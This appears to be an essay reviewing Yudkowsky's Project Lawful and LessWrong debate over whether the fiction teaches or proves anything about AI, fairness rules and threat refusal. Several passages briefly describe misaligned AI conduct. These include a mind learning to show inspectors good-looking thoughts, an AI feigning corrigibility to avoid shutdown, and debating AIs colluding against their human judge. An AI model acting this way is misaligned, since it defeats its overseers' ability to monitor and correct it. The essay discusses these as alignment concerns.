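The two revolutions suggest that the date matters less than what the soldiers expect each other to do. Dath ilan's rehearsals are meant to shape those expectations, since everyone in the army has grown up watching the whole population practice and knows that the others have too. That makes Keltham's claim more plausible for dath ilan than it would be for us. The weak point is the surveillance that came with the secret AI policy. A government that can watch everyone can find the soldiers most likely to refuse and send them somewhere else before the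 eclipse.

### Results without the means

The most common complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 question-and-answer session was that he described how well dath ilan works without explaining how. One reader, who found the session both enlightening and frustrating, said many answers came down to dath ilan being better at coordination or economics, "so it just works". The reader didn't expect Yudkowsky to have solved problems that nobody on Earth has solved, but thought it would have been more honest for him to say he didn't know how dath ilan had done it. The answers he did give felt to this reader a bit like showing off.

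Another commenter explained why the missing details matter. Our institutions are often shoddy partly because they have to withstand cheating, and an improvement that looks sensible may not withstand it. If professional detectives replaced juries, they would know more about crime but would rarely learn which of their past verdicts were wrong, so they could grow more confident in bad rules of thumb and convict many innocent people. Asking someone smarter to design a better system would mean trusting them not to rig it.

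Project Lawful addresses some of these criticisms. Its account of the elections, including the vote limits and the 60-day wait, is much more specific than anything the 2021 readers complained about. It still doesn't explain how a world like ours could become dath ilan, and the hidden history gives Yudkowsky a convenient excuse, since his characters don't know either.

The other difficulty is that Yudkowsky built the revised dath ilan around people like himself, so its institutions only have to work for them. The commenter who brought up juries doubted that even this would be enough, since many of our problems come from incentives, which smarter people would follow more skillfully. Smarter drug regulators would catch more errors in applications, but smarter companies would hide them better, and patients would be no better off.

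Someone replied that a smarter public would change the incentives. Regulators couldn't convince people that slow drug approvals keep them safe, and cities couldn't win support for housing rules whose flaws would be obvious to anyone who understood supply and demand. The critic was persuaded, and added that it was too bad evolution hadn't made humans that smart.

That is a good defense of dath ilan as consistent fiction, but it makes the society less useful as a model. If the elections and markets work because the average voter can recognize a bad argument about drug approval, a country that copied these institutions without such voters would have little reason to expect the same results. Some parts might work elsewhere. For example, naming one person who answers for each rule doesn't obviously require a population of people like Yudkowsky, and a single city could try it.

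## Whether the fiction can teach or prove anything about AGI

People who disagree about the value of Project Lawful are often judging different things. The story could explain Yudkowsky's ideas well even if those ideas are wrong, change readers' minds for good or bad reasons, or provide evidence of how real AI will behave. The case for its value is strongest when it is judged as an explanation and weakest when it is judged as evidence.

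### What the priests have to do with AI

The story presents many of its ideas about AI through religion. The gods of Golarion are far more intelligent than people but can send them only short, unclear messages, so a priest often has to work out what a god would want after circumstances have changed. L Rudolf L calls this a reversed version of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI more intelligent than its makers pursue the goals they intend. In the story, the priests want the more intelligent mind to steer them.

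A good priest is therefore corrigible, meaning that she lets those she serves correct or redirect her. According to L Rudolf L, Aspexia, the high priestess of Cheliax, gets emotional only once, when someone finally explains corrigibility as well as she could. A commenter on the review says that many readers get an intuitive sense of corrigibility from the characters before they read anything technical about it. The commenter adds that readers also come to see why it is risky to reward a mind for having nice, readable thoughts, because the mind learns to produce thoughts that look good to the inspector, which makes it harder to find out what it is really doing.

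An intuitive explanation of corrigibility would be useful, because even experts confuse it with other ideas. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a chat log, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah realizes he has been using the word for an AI that keeps learning what its users want. Yudkowsky, who chose the word, meant whatever would keep an AI from wanting to kill you after you had built it slightly wrong. An AI that is learning what people want may accept corrections only until it thinks it has learned enough.

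Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives three reasons why a weak AI might accept a correction. It might be corrigible, it might want what is good and find the correction helpful, or it might want something else and calculate that resisting would get it shut down. Cheliax is full of people who obey for something like the last reason, because Cheliax tortures those who don't. Readers can tell these people apart from Aspexia because the authors show what each character is thinking, which is a big advantage over studying a real AI.

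Project Lawful can make Aspexia corrigible just by portraying her that way. MIRI tried to describe a corrigible AI mathematically and failed. Some of its attempts gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down. The story can show readers what researchers are looking for, but it doesn't bring researchers closer to building it.

### Extracting the lessons

Thomas Kwa thought many people would miss the lessons. In *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* (April 2022), he asked fans to write them up as essays like the Sequences, Yudkowsky's earlier series on how to reason. Kwa reads fiction for enjoyment and had read HPMOR like any other novel. Friends who got more out of it had stopped, perhaps after every chapter, to think about each character's goals and predict what came next. Few people will do that for a story this long, and Kwa thought most of the lessons were in a small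 part of the text. Yudkowsky was unlikely to write the essays himself, because glowfic was the only kind of writing that didn't exhaust him.

Kwa's list of possible topics included how small pieces of evidence add up, and why you should reward someone who helped you even if you weren't in contact with them at the time. He also suggested asking whether Keltham's habit of treating every custom as the result of rational people responding to each other works in real life.

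Another LessWrong user has since argued that the lessons are "a package deal". This user says you have to watch characters try an idea, sometimes failing and sometimes succeeding, and you have to care what happens to them. A reader in Kwa's thread had similarly said that the explicit lessons are already short, but the context in which characters put them into practice is hard to shorten.

Kwa said he would lower his opinion of glowfic if several people tried to write such essays and none were good. Someone offered $300 to anyone whose attempt earned 100 karma, LessWrong's measure of votes, by the end of the year. One fan wrote two posts, one building on a passage about corrigibility and the other loosely inspired by the story's decision theory. Neither seemed to qualify, and few people responded. The person who offered the money later lost interest, partly because of a "lack of evidence"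 that glowfic had done much for anyone's rationality.

This was a weak test, since few people tried and karma measures popularity. It also can't settle the argument with those who think the lessons have to be taken as a whole, because both they and people who think the fiction has little to teach would expect extracts to be received poorly.

### A lesson about fairness, with numbers

The lessons also have to be right, and one about fairness is easy to check. In dath ilan, children work in pairs on a puzzle that pays out 12 candies called jellychips. Sometimes one child has to work much harder than the other. Somebody suggests that each child say how hard the work felt and that the pair divide the chips in that ratio.

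A reader compared this with the Shapley value, a formula that dath ilan's adults use to divide a joint gain. It gives each party the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose one child put in effort worth 3 chips and the other put in effort worth 1. They earned 12 chips, so their gain was 8. Neither could have solved the puzzle alone, so whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds all 8. Each child therefore gets the average, 4, plus the value of their effort, which makes the split 7 to 5.

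| Rule | Chips for the harder worker | Chips for the other | Gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 9 | 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Equal split | 6 | 6 | 3 and 5 |

The children's rule leaves the harder worker three times as far ahead as the other, although the puzzle needed both of them. The reader excuses the mistake because the characters are children, but someone who remembers only this scene will remember the wrong rule.

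Both the children's rule and the Shapley value also depend on people reporting their effort honestly. If the harder worker claims an effort of 5 instead of 3, she gets 10 chips under the children's rule and 8 under the Shapley value, one too many in each case. The reader points out that people in Golarion split the chips equally, which gives nobody a reason to lie.

Another reader wrote fan fiction about a bigger problem. In it, Keltham asks Hell for his Shapley value, expecting about half of his project's profits, and a devil agrees at once. The devil then tells him that some devils can veto projects of this kind. If one devil has a veto, the project needs Keltham, Cheliax and that devil, so each gets a third of the profits.

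It then turns out that every devil on a very large committee has a veto. With *n* devils, the project needs *n* + 2 parties, and Keltham's share is 1/(*n* + 2). His share would fall to 10 percent with eight devils and to 1 percent with 98, although he would be contributing as much as before.

The parody offers no fix for this except having Keltham tell the committee to go to Hell. That seems like the right answer, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which takes the list of parties and their powers as given. It would need a separate argument about which vetoes deserve payment.

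A commenter also questioned how much the mathematics proves. L Rudolf L had written that anyone who doesn't follow the story's solutions will provably do something obviously dumb in some situation. The commenter replied that this isn't true of the Shapley value, which is the only rule that meets a certain list of conditions, because you can reject one of the conditions without being irrational. If your beliefs about probability are inconsistent, someone can offer you a set of bets that loses you money whatever happens, but a different idea of fairness doesn't by itself expose you to such bets. L Rudolf L called this a fair point.

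The commenter also mentioned an alternative, the ROSE value, which drops one of the conditions and is designed to resist threats. It came out of an attempt to predict the ending of Project Lawful and is probably the best example of the story leading to original work. People can check the mathematics without reading the fiction.

### Threats and deterrents

Readers have had more trouble with the story's lesson about threats. Keltham says you should fight anyone who demands your shoes and threatens to break your arm, even though losing the shoes would hurt you less. The reasoning comes from functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Under this theory, you should choose as if you were setting the output of a procedure that other people, including anyone thinking of threatening you, may be able to predict.

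One reader in Kwa's thread thought the scene was about Keltham being wrong, because dath ilan has worked hard to create a society where refusing threats pays off and he hasn't noticed that he has left it. A later commenter who had read much further said that refusing threats was a considered philosophical position and important to the plot, but that the authors still hadn't fully explained it. So an attentive reader could take the opposite lesson from the same scene. Another reader found the arguments for many of the apparent lessons so unconvincing that they often confirmed the reader's view that the lessons were wrong.

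The story's advice is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If you think $5 is fair and are offered $3, you accept about 70 percent of the time. The proposer, who keeps $7 if you accept, then gets $4.90 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer.

This works only if both people have roughly the same idea of what is fair. A commenter imagined a silk merchant who meets several robbers on one journey, each of whom can force a deal by threatening to burn the silk. If the merchant accepts an equal split every time, he has an eighth of his silk left after three robbers. Someone replied that the merchant should burn all the silk rather than hand over even 1 percent.

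L Rudolf L raised the harder case of the 1950s, when the United States threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. If the Soviets had followed the rule of ignoring threats, how could the Americans have convinced them that this was a deterrent? L Rudolf L suspects that nobody has worked out the mathematics.

One commenter saw no conflict between refusing threats and deterrence, because both just make sure that others can't use threats to get more than their fair share. But the two governments disagreed about what was fair in Berlin, which is why the Americans wanted a deterrent. Another commenter suggested that the difference lies in whether the two sides have compatible values. A third had already argued that morality can't decide the matter, because decision theory is supposed to work for people with any values.

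The gods of Golarion instead ask whether Keltham truly prefers destruction. By that standard, the American policy looks like a threat the Soviets should have ignored, since the United States would probably have preferred losing West Berlin to fighting a nuclear war.

The problem may matter for AI too. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Shah suggests training two AIs by having them debate in front of a human judge. Yudkowsky assumes that the AIs will use this kind of decision theory to cooperate with each other unless someone prevents it.

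### Whether the story changes minds

L Rudolf L is the best-documented example of someone who learned from the story. It showed how Yudkowsky's ideas fit together, which the Sequences hadn't done, but it didn't make L Rudolf L agree with him. L Rudolf L still considered Yudkowsky's predictions about AI risk less reliable than those of a tested scientific theory. A later follow-up compared the ideas to a theory in macroeconomics, which sometimes makes coherent predictions but is much less precise than physics.

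None of the commenters on that review says the story changed their opinion of how dangerous AGI is. Some already shared Yudkowsky's concern, so their opinions had little room to change. The reader who finished it in six weeks already loved nearly everything Yudkowsky had written, and regretted that the future wouldn't be long enough for people to recognize the story as a great work.

Kwa credits HPMOR with starting discussions about taking responsibility for outcomes, and guesses that the Sequences account for several percent of the rationality community's total impact. If he is right, Yudkowsky's writing can be very influential. But the larger claim is about the Sequences, which are essays, and there is no similar evidence for Project Lawful.

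A reader of Yudkowsky's conversation with Shah described how fiction might change someone's mind without giving them a good reason. In the conversation, Yudkowsky calls himself a time-traveler from a world where alignment turned out to be hard and everybody died. The reader knew this was tongue-in-cheek and didn't become more worried, but "almost did". A real survivor's testimony would be excellent evidence, and the reader had to make an effort not to treat the passage as such testimony. The reader also objected to the question "Have you met dath ilani?", although somebody in the conversation had already flagged it as a bad argument.

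### Fictional evidence

Another LessWrong user accused Yudkowsky of writing in ways that exploit people's insecurity about their intelligence. One example was his habit of appealing to "a fictional utopia of fictional geniuses" who agree that you are wrong. Someone replied that this was among the most problematic things Yudkowsky does, because an invented world can differ from ours in almost any way. The commenter recommended learning from real history instead, and cited Yudkowsky's own essay against treating events in fiction as evidence.

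L Rudolf L makes the same point about Project Lawful and thinks the authors arranged the gods in a way that makes functional decision theory and corrigibility important. A standard example shows what functional decision theory needs. You are stranded in a desert without your wallet, and a driver who can tell whether you are lying offers to take you to town if you promise to pay $10 when you get there. If you are selfish and would break the promise once safely in town, you can't honestly make it, so the driver leaves you to die. If you follow functional decision theory, you would pay, so you get the ride.

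The theory does well here because the driver can see what you are going to do. The gods can similarly check whether Keltham really prefers destruction. How well real AIs will be able to read each other's intentions is an open question, and inventing gods who can do it doesn't help answer it. L Rudolf L adds that writers can hardly avoid building in such assumptions, because they write the world as they think it works.

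Yudkowsky still has a good argument for inventing detailed scenarios. In the conversation with Shah, he complains that optimists about AI stay vague. Someone who talks about an AI that "just helps humans" can imagine it designing molecular machines when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. A detailed scenario forces them to choose between the two. Fiction can do the same by showing that two attractive features of a plan are incompatible.

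However, describing a scenario in detail doesn't show how likely it is. Yudkowsky described a more powerful successor to MuZero, an AI that learns to play games. In his scenario, the successor comes to understand people the way an earlier program might understand the enemies in Super Mario Bros., and starts planning around them. Shah agreed that this would end badly if the AI had a harmful goal, but wanted to know why it would have one. Yudkowsky offered to make up some "weird false specifics", but Shah said they probably wouldn't change his mind much about how hard alignment is. He already accepted that disaster was possible and was asking why Yudkowsky considered it nearly certain.

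Details can also be wrong, even when the writer knows the field well. One of the most concrete parts of Yudkowsky's scenario was out of date within a few years. In the scenario, people never get language models to write out lines of reasoning that lead to interesting new designs, and a different kind of AI ends the world. Today's leading language models do much of their hardest work by writing out their reasoning. Yudkowsky had allowed that fairly small changes to the models might make a difference, and his argument about harmful goals doesn't depend on this detail.

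A number in a story can also look like evidence. According to Kwa, Yudkowsky reads the Keepers' forecast of 97 percent as dath ilan's chance of solving alignment. Yudkowsky invented both the number and the Keepers, whose superb forecasting makes it sound impressive.

People have still used dath ilan's good prospects in arguments about the real world. In a dispute over whether Yudkowsky considers other people "criminally insane", one LessWrong user said dath ilan was about 95 percent likely to solve alignment and contrasted this with Yudkowsky's near-certainty that we are heading for extinction. Another user answered that a world with a median IQ of 140 would obviously be better off than ours. That may well be true, but the forecast is not evidence for it. The forecast is better evidence that Yudkowsky believes a sufficiently careful civilization could probably solve alignment and that ours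 is not careful enough.
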